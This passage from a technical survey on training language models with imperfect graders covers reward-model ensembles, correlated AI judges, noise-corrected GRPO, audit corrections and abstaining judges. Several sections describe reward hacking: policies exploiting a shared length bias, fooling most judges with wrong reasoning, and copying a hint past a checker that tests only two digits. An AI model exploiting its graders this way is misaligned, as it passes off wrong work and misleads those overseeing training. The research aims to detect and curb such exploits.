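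Penalizing disagreement among reward models may not stop a policy from exploiting a bias they share, such as a preference for longer responses. Suppose three reward models add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for every extra sentence. Ten extra sentences raise the average score by 10 points but the standard deviation by only 1.6. Even after subtracting the standard deviation, the longer response gains 8.4 points, because all three models reward length and differ only in how much.

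More generally, suppose each of k graders makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two graders' errors is ρ. Then

expected variance among the graders = σ² × (1 − ρ)

variance of their average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If five graders' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.8, the expected variance among their scores on the same response (dividing by k − 1, where k is the number of graders) is only 20% of σ², while the error in their average score still has 84% of σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that judges built from related data, architectures and preference signals can share the errors that optimization finds.

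For AI judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

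k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

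Some of these errors may be disputable, since many items were chosen because human annotators disagreed about them. But the figure was similar, at 2.48 votes, on a task where the panel was 88.7% accurate, and it was 2.0 on preference pairs from RewardBench, a reward model benchmark. In the main experiment, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy relative to independent judges.

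The same weakness appears when a policy trains against a panel of different models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was four models' average confidence that a solution was right. Three were frozen models from different developers, and the fourth was the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but the policy still found patterns of reasoning that led most of the judges to accept wrong solutions.

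Agreement is probably least reassuring on hard prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges without a reference answer tend to solve the problem themselves. If several of them make the same mistake, they will all approve a response that repeats it, and both the variance and the penalty will be close to zero.

### Responses unlike the training data

Ensembles are best at flagging unreliable rewards for responses that resemble the training data but are hard to rank. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses far from that data, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest the ensemble members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

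In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model's accuracy changes on responses unlike its training data. They trained the model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its preference data, and called a response *unsupported* if it contained a token with essentially no chance of appearing in that data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving only supported responses, but on just 58.1% of those with unsupported responses, where chance is 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as PPO continued. Neither the worst-case nor the uncertainty-weighted rule, each using four reward models, reliably prevented overoptimization.

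Their own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. It reached the highest gold reward in their experiments. They also criticize ensemble penalties for distorting the rewards of familiar responses, which the reward model could have scored correctly.

However, any method that discourages unfamiliar responses will discourage some good ones. In the first table, B's scores of 4, 4 and 10 could mean that model 3's score is too high, or that B is excellent and the other two scores are too low. The uncertainty-weighted rule makes B less likely in both cases. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may restrict exploration of unusual responses, good or bad, and may be too conservative about good ones.

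That harm is likely to be greatest on hard prompts. When the policy usually fails, its few correct solutions may use approaches that were rare in the reward models' training data. Giving those solutions a negative advantage makes the policy even less likely to produce them.

Penalizing uncertain rewards lowers the risk of making the policy worse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows that reward models with identical configurations can disagree, and proposes limiting changes to the policy where the reward variance is high. In its illustrative example, accounting for the variance reduced the chance of ending up below the initial policy from 39% to 0.15%. This approach is worthwhile if the starting policy is already useful and the reward model is the main source of risk. It is less attractive if training is meant to find solutions that the policy rarely produces.

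### From an ensemble to a predicted distribution

Some newer methods replace the ensemble with a single model that predicts a range of possible rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the reward for training from such a distribution. One of its two routes is distributionally robust optimization, which assumes that the true distribution may be somewhat worse than the predicted one. In its standard form, this gives

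effective reward = −τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ))

where a smaller τ means more caution. The earlier rules are special cases or close relatives. As τ grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. For B in the first table, with τ = 1, it gives 4.4, compared with 5 for A.

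That formula changes only the reward, whereas UARM changes how GRPO normalizes it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) motivates this change with a prompt that asks for a "brief and practical tip". One of four responses gives a short, useful tip and scores 8. Another is long and full of bold text and buzzwords, and the reward model wrongly gives it 20. The mean of the four scores is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66. Without the score of 20, the mean would be 5.3, below the good response's score.

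UARM's reward model predicts quantiles instead of one score. With ten equal steps, for example, it predicts the values that the true rating should fall below 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time. The median serves as the reward. The training loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, it penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an equally large overestimate.

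Predicted quantiles can be overconfident, so UARM calibrates them with a form of *conformal prediction*, using rated responses held out of training. For each of these responses, it counts how many neighbouring steps it must join for the narrowest run of that many steps to include the true rating. It then chooses the count that is enough for about 90% of them. For a new response, the narrowest run of that many steps is the prediction interval, and a wide interval marks an uncertain reward.

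During policy training, UARM converts the interval's width into a noise variance and subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards:

noise variance of a response = (interval width / 1.645)²

signal variance = variance of the group's rewards − average noise variance

advantage = signal / (signal + noise) × (reward − group mean) / √signal

In the last line, signal and noise are the two variances, and the noise variance is the one for the individual response. If the signal variance would be negative, UARM sets it to a tiny positive number.

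### What UARM does to the example, and to a whole prompt

Pan and colleagues report that the bad response's advantage falls almost to zero. They give no interval widths, but any plausible ones would still give the good response a negative advantage. The group's variance is about 44. If the noise variance is 100 for the bad response and 4 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 28, which leaves a signal variance of 16. The bad response's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 16/116 × 11/4 = 0.38. The good response gets 16/20 × (−1/4) = −0.20, slightly worse than before.

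UARM still subtracts the ordinary mean of 9, which includes the unreliable 20, so the good response cannot get a positive advantage. If UARM weighted the mean by the same reliability factors, the mean would be 6.1, which is below the good response's reward. As published, UARM reduces the reward for the exploit but keeps the penalty on the good response.

Unlike a subtracted penalty, this method still has an effect when all responses are equally uncertain. Its advantages then equal GRPO's multiplied by √(signal variance / total variance). If three quarters of the variance is noise, every advantage is half its usual size. This multiplier differs between prompts, so unreliable prompts have less influence, although Pan and colleagues describe this case as a return to standard GRPO. HERO, which a later section covers, does the opposite and gives a prompt more weight when the scores of its responses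 vary more.

The conversion from interval width to noise appears to make the noise variance four times too large. For a normal distribution, 1.645 standard deviations is half the width of a 90% interval, but the formula uses the full width. With accurate intervals, any group in which noise is at least a quarter of the variance would have no estimated signal, and its prompt would hardly affect training. Halving the width first would correct this.

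### What the coverage theorem assumes

Pan and colleagues prove that the interval, when set to the 90% level, contains the true rating at least 90% of the time. The proof requires the new response and the calibration responses to be *exchangeable*, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, because the policy changes and begins to produce responses that score unusually high. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals less reliable.

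The 90% is also an average, so coverage could be 94.4% on nine tenths of prompts and only 50% on the hardest tenth. A second theorem guarantees approximately correct coverage for almost every individual response, but it requires more conditions: an ever larger calibration set, independent samples, predicted quantiles that approach the true ones, and a distribution of ratings with a single peak. The last condition fails if raters split into two camps, and the predicted quantiles are likely to be least accurate where the training data are sparse.

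The experiments test whether UARM's uncertainty estimates identify which of its predictions are reliable. For each method, Pan and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the predicted ratings on the half of a test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Deep ensemble | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
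| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM has the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead over the best alternative is small on the first two. All three include ratings of single responses, so different zero points are not a problem here. The paper's abstract also reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but these experiments use fixed responses and do not train a policy. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in online reinforcement learning to future work. Those tests would have to include the responses for which the calibration data are least informative.

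## Reweighting by estimated error rate

If a developer has measured how often the grader accepts wrong responses and rejects right ones, they can rescale the update so that on average it equals the update a perfect grader would have produced. Rescaling also makes the update noisier, most of all on prompts where the grader performs near chance. If the update becomes too noisy, the developer has to give those prompts less weight or, in the extreme, none.

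### The backward correction

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, borrow a method from supervised learning with mislabelled data. They replace each observed reward r with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

The earlier grader accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so J = 0.5. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4 for an accepted response and (0 − 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.6 for a rejected one. A correct response therefore averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as with a perfect grader. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of correction a *backward correction* in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

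GRPO's normalization cancels this correction, as it does any shift or scaling of the rewards, but under Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect grader's rewards would have had. They get it by subtracting the variance that the grader's errors add:

true variance ≈ variance of corrected rewards − [m × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²

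Here m is the group's mean corrected reward. At a true pass rate of 10%, the example grader gives 0.91 − 0.82 = 0.09, which is correct, and the advantage gap rises from 1.05 back to 3.33.

That calculation assumes unlimited responses, while the experiments used five per prompt. If the grader accepts one of the five, the estimated variance is −0.08. The algorithm replaces negative estimates with a small positive number, and dividing by its square root can make the advantages very large. This would happen in 31% of groups on this hard prompt.

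### What noise-corrected GRPO gained

To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the grader's mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this gave about 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, enough to estimate J to within 24% of its true value, with 95% confidence, for both maths reward models they used. But a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than a changed number, in which case the false positive rate during training would be higher than the estimate.

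The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO. With perfect rewards, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%.

| Policy | Source of errors | FPR | FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
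| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 40% | 50% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath reward model | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath reward model | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

It is less clear why the correction helped. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so under Dr. GRPO they multiplied every advantage by the same number. Their optimizer, AdamW, largely ignores the overall scale of the loss, so the multiplication mainly changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Lowering the penalty's coefficient by a factor of J would change that balance equally. A developer might therefore get much the same gain without measuring any error rates. The correction usually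 still helped under different clipping settings, but that doesn't settle this question. In one row of the table, the corrected run beat training with perfect rewards by 5 points, which removing bias cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regularizer.

The GRPO runs suggest how much of this could be chance. In one control, the team corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own argument should have left the advantages unchanged. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They read the drop as evidence that the variance estimate is necessary. If the advantages were exactly the same, the 3.7-point drop is random variation between runs, and it is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full correction.

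### The forward correction

The false positive rate can be hard to measure. Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, and reweights the responses so that the expected update points in the right direction. The following weights have this property: FNR for an accepted response and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. Averaged over the grader's errors, they give

correct response: (1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0

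incorrect response: FPR × FNR + (1 − FPR) × (FNR − 1) = −J

On average, the optimizer directly lowers the probability of incorrect responses and does not directly change that of correct ones. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the probability that incorrect responses lose goes to correct ones, and the expected update is J times the clean update. The false positive rate affects the size of the expected update but not its direction.

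The forward correction also avoids dividing by J. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, J is 0.1, so the backward correction assigns rewards of 6 and −4, while the forward correction uses weights of 0.5 and −0.5. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

One study estimates the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and a recheck of 60 rejected responses finds 6 that are correct. About 60 of the 600 rejected responses are therefore correct, and the estimated false negative rate is 60 / 460 = 13%. If the rechecking model also accepts 10% of wrong answers, the estimate rises to 22%. This matters because a language model verifier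 in the same study accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, according to Gupta and Joshi.

In an experiment with injected false negatives that depended on the answer's format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. Uncorrected noise also hurt performance outside the training task, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

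### One error rate for many prompts

These corrections assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on maths problems where half of the reference answers were wrong answers the model had produced. The correction did no better than plain GRPO and scored over 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi add that it failed even with the true noise rates.

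A single error rate cannot describe such data. J is close to 1 on the prompts with right labels and slightly negative on the others, so the average of about 0.5 describes neither group. Correcting with the average enlarges good and bad updates equally. The bad updates would need a negative weight, but a developer who knew which prompts produced them could fix the labels instead.

Less extreme variation causes a milder version of the problem. If J is 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, a correction based on the average doubles every advantage, and each prompt in the second half still has a ninth of the influence of one in the first. Zhou and colleagues' judge missed far more correct responses on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests that real graders can vary widely too. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows a separate pair of rates for each prompt, but they leave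 estimating those rates to future work.

Estimating J separately for each prompt takes many labeled responses. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses and error rates near one half, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the policy solves the prompt 2% of the time, finding 50 correct responses means sampling and labeling about 2,500. Pooling similar prompts requires fewer labels but hides the differences within each pool. Sometimes finding the worst prompts and repairing their graders is enough. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives predicted by Zhang's check for leaky tests.

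### Three prompts and two rules

Suppose a developer does know J for three prompts, and it is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose also that all three teach the same thing, so that each contributes J times a common signal, plus independent noise of equal size. The developer multiplies each prompt's advantages by a weight w and adds up the results:

signal-to-noise ratio = Σ(w × J) / √(Σw²)

Removing the bias requires weighting each prompt by w = 1/J, so that its expected update is the same as under a perfect grader. The weights must instead be proportional to J to maximize the signal-to-noise ratio.

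| Weights | J = 0.9 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.1 | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/J | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 3.00 | 10.26 | 0.29 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| J | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Equal, worst prompt dropped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 0.99 |

With weights of 1/J, the worst prompt contributes a third of the signal but 95% of the noise variance. A developer would have to average over 12.5 times as many batches to get the same signal-to-noise ratio as with weights of J.

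As J approaches zero, so does the best weight, which is why dropping near-chance prompts works almost as well as reweighting them. Dropping the third prompt instead of giving it a weight of 0.1 lowers the ratio by less than 1%. In a large pool of equally weighted prompts, adding another one improves the ratio only if its J exceeds about half the average.

Mistakes in estimating J also matter much more under the 1/J rule. If the true J is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.1, an estimate of 0.02 is quite likely, and it would raise the prompt's weight from 10 to 50. Under the other rule, the weight would only fall from 0.1 to 0.02.

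GRPO's normalization roughly satisfies the assumption of equal noise, but the signal then depends on the pass rate p as well as on J, because it is proportional to p(1 − p) times Rad and colleagues' advantage gap. A prompt with a 10% pass rate and an exact checker gives the same signal as one with a 50% pass rate whose grader makes each kind of error 20% of the time. Maximizing the signal-to-noise ratio would therefore reduce the weight of hard prompts even when their rewards are exact. Some methods instead favour prompts with low pass rates, as the 1/p weights in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) do. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar warn that a wrongly accepted response to a hard prompt then gets the largest weight.

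### When the worst prompt teaches something different

The case for weights of J depends on the prompts being interchangeable. Suppose the first two prompts teach routine algebra and the third teaches a proof technique that neither of them uses. The algebra prompts can't teach that technique, even if their rewards are accurate. With weights of J, the policy learns the technique at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, compared with 0.81 for what the first prompt teaches, which is an 81-fold gap. With equal weights, the gap is only ninefold. If the third prompt is dropped, the policy doesn't learn the technique at all.

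Weights of 1/J would restore equal speeds but would not make the third prompt's reward more informative. A weight multiplies signal and noise alike, so the signal-to-noise ratio for the technique alone is 0.1 at any weight. Matching the first prompt's precision takes 81 times as many responses. A better grader that raised J from 0.1 to 0.5 at the same noise level would reduce the number of responses needed by a factor of 25.

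In practice, extra sampling may help less than calculated. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected errors and different numbers of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap caused by the errors persisted even with far more responses.

### Soft votes and hard filters

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) directly compares weighting with dropping, but for individual responses rather than whole prompts. The policies train on test problems without reference answers. The policy writes 64 responses to a problem, the most common final answer becomes the label, and responses that match it earn a reward of 1. On hard problems, the most common answer is often wrong.

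To improve the label, a second language model turns each response into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the response's answer. If they match, the response counts as verified and gets extra votes. Suppose 30 responses give a wrong answer, 2 of them verified, and 20 give the right one, 8 of them verified. If each verified response gets five votes and each of the others gets one, the right answer wins 52 to 38, whereas a plain majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

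On AIME 2024, this verifier had a precision of only 25 to 39%, so most of the responses it approved were wrong. Precision also depends on how often the policy is right, and the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that 14 to 21% of the responses were correct. They also imply that J was between 0.21 and 0.36, so the verifier was weak but better than chance.

| Policy | Verifier precision | AIME 2024, majority vote | AIME 2024, weighted vote |
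|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.2% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |

The weighted vote beat the plain one for all five policies on all three maths benchmarks, although some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. A weight of 5 worked best, and weights of 2 and 10 gave similar results. Counting only verified responses made the results worse. Under this hard filter, two verified responses with the same wrong answer are enough to set the label, even if 40 unverified responses give the right one. With a weight of 5, the right answer wins by 40 votes to 10.

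The hard filter fails because it discards the evidence in the unverified responses, which is often better than the verifier's. The same argument applies to dropping whole prompts only if a near-chance prompt holds information that the remaining prompts lack. The experiment also shows that soft weighting needs a reasonably capable verifier. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, the labels were less stable than under a plain majority vote.

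### Projected audit correction

Error rates and prompt weights do not identify which accepted responses are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record cannot identify them either if the grader is its only source of information about correctness. Two scenarios that differ only in which accepted responses are correct produce the same rewards, gradients and policy. No monitoring method that uses only this record can distinguish the two scenarios or guarantee that it will reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses.

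Their *projected audit correction* therefore uses correctness labels, which they call audits, on some of the accepted responses. In each update, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the acceptance probability, which is the direction ordinary training follows.
2. Compute h, the gradient of the probability of the responses that the audits found to be wrong.
3. Remove from h the part that points along g, leaving a vector h′ at right angles to g.
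4. Update the policy in the direction g − λh′, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Because h′ is perpendicular to g, the correction does not change how fast the acceptance probability rises. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so any probability the correction removes from wrong accepted responses goes to correct ones.

For example, suppose there are two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), and the audits cover every accepted error. Ordinary training raises acceptance by 1 unit, of which 0.6 goes to wrong responses and 0.4 to correct ones. Since h′ = (0, 0.8), the update with λ = 1 is (1, −0.8). Acceptance still rises by 1 unit, but the probability of wrong responses falls by 0.04 and that of correct responses rises by 1.04. With λ = 0.5, wrong responses would still become more common, but more slowly than under ordinary training.

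Moya and colleagues tested the method on simple simulated decision problems and on one language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned a reward. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of correct responses, responses that exploited the checker, and responses that it rejected, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

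| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% |
| With projected audit correction | All | 97.2% |
| With projected audit correction | One quarter | 95.2% |

GRPO alone reached 99.4% acceptance, so nearly all of its rewards came from copying. The result with one quarter audited is more interesting, because a developer who can audit every accepted response could use those labels as the reward. But this is an easy case for partial auditing, because the hint enabled the same exploit on every prompt. Unrelated errors on different prompts would probably require many more audits.

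The theory also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response. If it sometimes does, the correction can reduce the number of wrong responses the checker accepts while the policy produces fewer correct responses overall. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a larger model or against errors that arise naturally in a grader.

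## Letting the grader abstain or ask a stronger judge

Reweighting still uses every reward the grader produces, but a grader can instead withhold its least confident verdicts or pass those cases to a more accurate grader. Both options work only if the grader's confidence indicates when it is right, and continues to as the policy changes.

### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a grader gives a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses and picks the better one 75 times. Its confidence exceeds the threshold on 50 pairs, and it is right on 45 of them. Abstaining on the rest raises accuracy from 75% to 90% but halves coverage. The judge was right on 30 of the other 50 pairs, so abstaining discards verdicts that were better than chance.

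Training then needs a rule for the pairs without a verdict. The software can drop the pair, count it as a tie, or send it to a stronger grader or a person. Only the last option adds information. If the grader abstains mostly on hard prompts, dropping pairs or calling them ties removes much of what the policy could have learned there. (Training the policy itself to say "I don't know" is a different method, which a later section covers.)

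### Sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1

Xu and colleagues chose the last option. Their first grader is a preference model, built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on 6,766 human comparisons. It reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the difference between their rewards, so the unknown constant in each prompt's rewards cancels.

The model turns each pair into a vector φ and estimates its uncertainty as

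u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

where Σ summarizes the training pairs and λ is a scaling factor. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and grows with distance from them. It measures unfamiliarity, not how evenly people would split between the two responses. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar pairs but not with real disagreement between people.

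If u is below a threshold, the software uses the preference model's prediction. Otherwise it asks DeepSeek-R1, which answers that one response is better or that they are tied. The software converts a win into a probability close to 1, a loss into one close to 0 and a tie into 1/2, then takes the log-odds as the reward difference. With 95% for a win, a win is worth 2.94, a loss −2.94 and a tie 0. The advantage of a response is its average difference from the other K − 1 responses to the prompt:

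Aᵢ = (sum of the differences between response i and each other response) / (K − 1)

Suppose the preference model confidently puts response A ahead of B by 1, but is uncertain about both pairs that include C. DeepSeek-R1 prefers C to A and calls B and C a tie. The advantages are

A: (1 − 2.94) / 2 = −0.97

B: (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.50

C: (2.94 + 0) / 2 = 1.47

If the software dropped the tied pair instead, B and C would each have one comparison left, and their advantages would double to −1 and 2.94. The three advantages would no longer sum to zero, so the update would raise the overall probability of these responses as well as shift probability among them.

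Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so a prompt with many ties has little influence. GRPO would undo this because it does divide by the standard deviation. For example, if the judge calls five of the six pairs among four responses ties, the two responses in the remaining pair get advantages of 0.98 and −0.98, which GRPO would scale up to 1.41 and −1.41. If the judge had clearly ranked all four, GRPO would give the top response only 1.34.

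On RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 either the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random pairs, and compared the results. The table gives accuracy on the hard subset, where style favours the worse response.

| Share of all pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 10.7% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
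| 44.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Sending 44% of the pairs to the stronger judge closed 60% of the gap between the two graders. Some of the remaining gap may come from pairs on which the preference model has learned a bias, such as favouring longer answers. A measure of unfamiliarity can't flag these pairs when they resemble the training data.

DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs. At the 44% rate, the evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 with random ones. Across the whole benchmark, uncertainty routing was 4.8 points more accurate than random routing for the same number of calls, but interpolating between the thresholds suggests a lead of only about 2 points for the same time.

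### A smaller gain in the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge, was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the preference model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the win rate to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 received about as many randomly chosen pairs.

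At lower rates, random routing did worse than no routing. With about 6% and 9% of pairs going to the judge, random routing gave win rates of 26.5% and 27.7%, while uncertainty routing gave 28.9% both times. Surprisingly, using a much more accurate judge made the policy worse. This may be because the judge's verdicts enter the average as large fixed values, which can outweigh the preference model's finer distinctions. The drop could also be due to chance, and a chance swing of 1.6 points would be about as large as the best gain from uncertainty routing.

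### A guarantee on the accepted verdicts

Xu and colleagues picked their thresholds by hand, so nothing limits the error rate among the pairs the preference model decides itself. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share α of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

SCOPE first runs the judge on each pair of responses twice, once in each order, because many judges favour one position. It averages the two probabilities that response A is better and uses the entropy of the average as its measure of uncertainty. If the judge gives A 90% in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60% and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the judge gives A 90% in both orders, the entropy is 0.33.

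The threshold comes from a calibration set of pairs with human labels. For each candidate threshold, SCOPE adds 1 − α for every accepted verdict that is wrong and subtracts α for every one that is right. It then takes the loosest threshold whose total is −1 or less. With α = 10%, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration verdicts qualifies if at most 19 are wrong:

19 × 0.9 − 181 × 0.1 = −1

Simply matching the observed error rate would allow 20. The stricter rule makes room for the one new pair whose label is unknown.

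Coverage depends heavily on the judge and on α. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26.9% of pairs when it judged all of them. With α = 10%, it judged 24.6% of pairs and was wrong on 9.7% of those. Llama-3.1-70B judged 54.3% of pairs at the same α, but only 7.2% when α was 5%. These tests left out pairs that people had called ties, but during training many pairs may be near-ties, such as two equally wrong solutions.

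The statistical target can also be less strict than it sounds. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges and defers to a person unless a majority of them is confident. Its guarantee limits wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, including those on which the panel abstains. If the panel judged only 30% of pairs, a 10% limit would allow a third of its verdicts to be wrong.

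These thresholds are useful only if higher confidence goes with fewer errors. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this relationship weakens as a judge compares more candidates at once. They measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement with people, where 0 is ideal and about 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. When Qwen2.5-72B chose the best summary, this measure rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.34 with 20. Their remedy is to narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then pick one or abstain, and it kept the measure at 0.08 or below in both stages. A judge that picks the best response from a group of 8 or 16 would face this problem, but would avoid it by comparing the responses in pairs.

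### Does the guarantee survive training?

Like UARM's coverage theorem, SCOPE's guarantee assumes exchangeability. This assumption can hold for a single update if people label pairs that the current policy has just written for the same kind of prompts, but it no longer holds once the policy has changed.

Judges' errors change with the model they grade. Zhou and colleagues' judge missed far more of a stronger model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a reward model that scores reasoning steps lost accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeded.

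Training also selects for responses that the judge is confidently wrong about. Suppose that 1% of the accepted pairs in the calibration set contain a trick that always leads the judge to the wrong verdict with high confidence, and that the judge is wrong on 9% of the other accepted pairs. The overall error rate is 9.9%, which is within a 10% limit. If training raises the trick's share of accepted pairs to 30%, the error rate rises to 36%. Abstention doesn't prevent this, because the judge is confident on the pairs that contain the trick.

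Badshah and colleagues name distribution shift and strategic model behaviour as limitations. Recalibrating on fresh responses every few hundred steps would restore the guarantee, but the guarantee would lapse again as the policy changed. The new labels would at least show how fast the error rate is changing.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

In August 2026 the same team published a judge that tries to settle its doubts first. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) covers factual questions, where the judge decides whether a single answer is right without seeing a reference:

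1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
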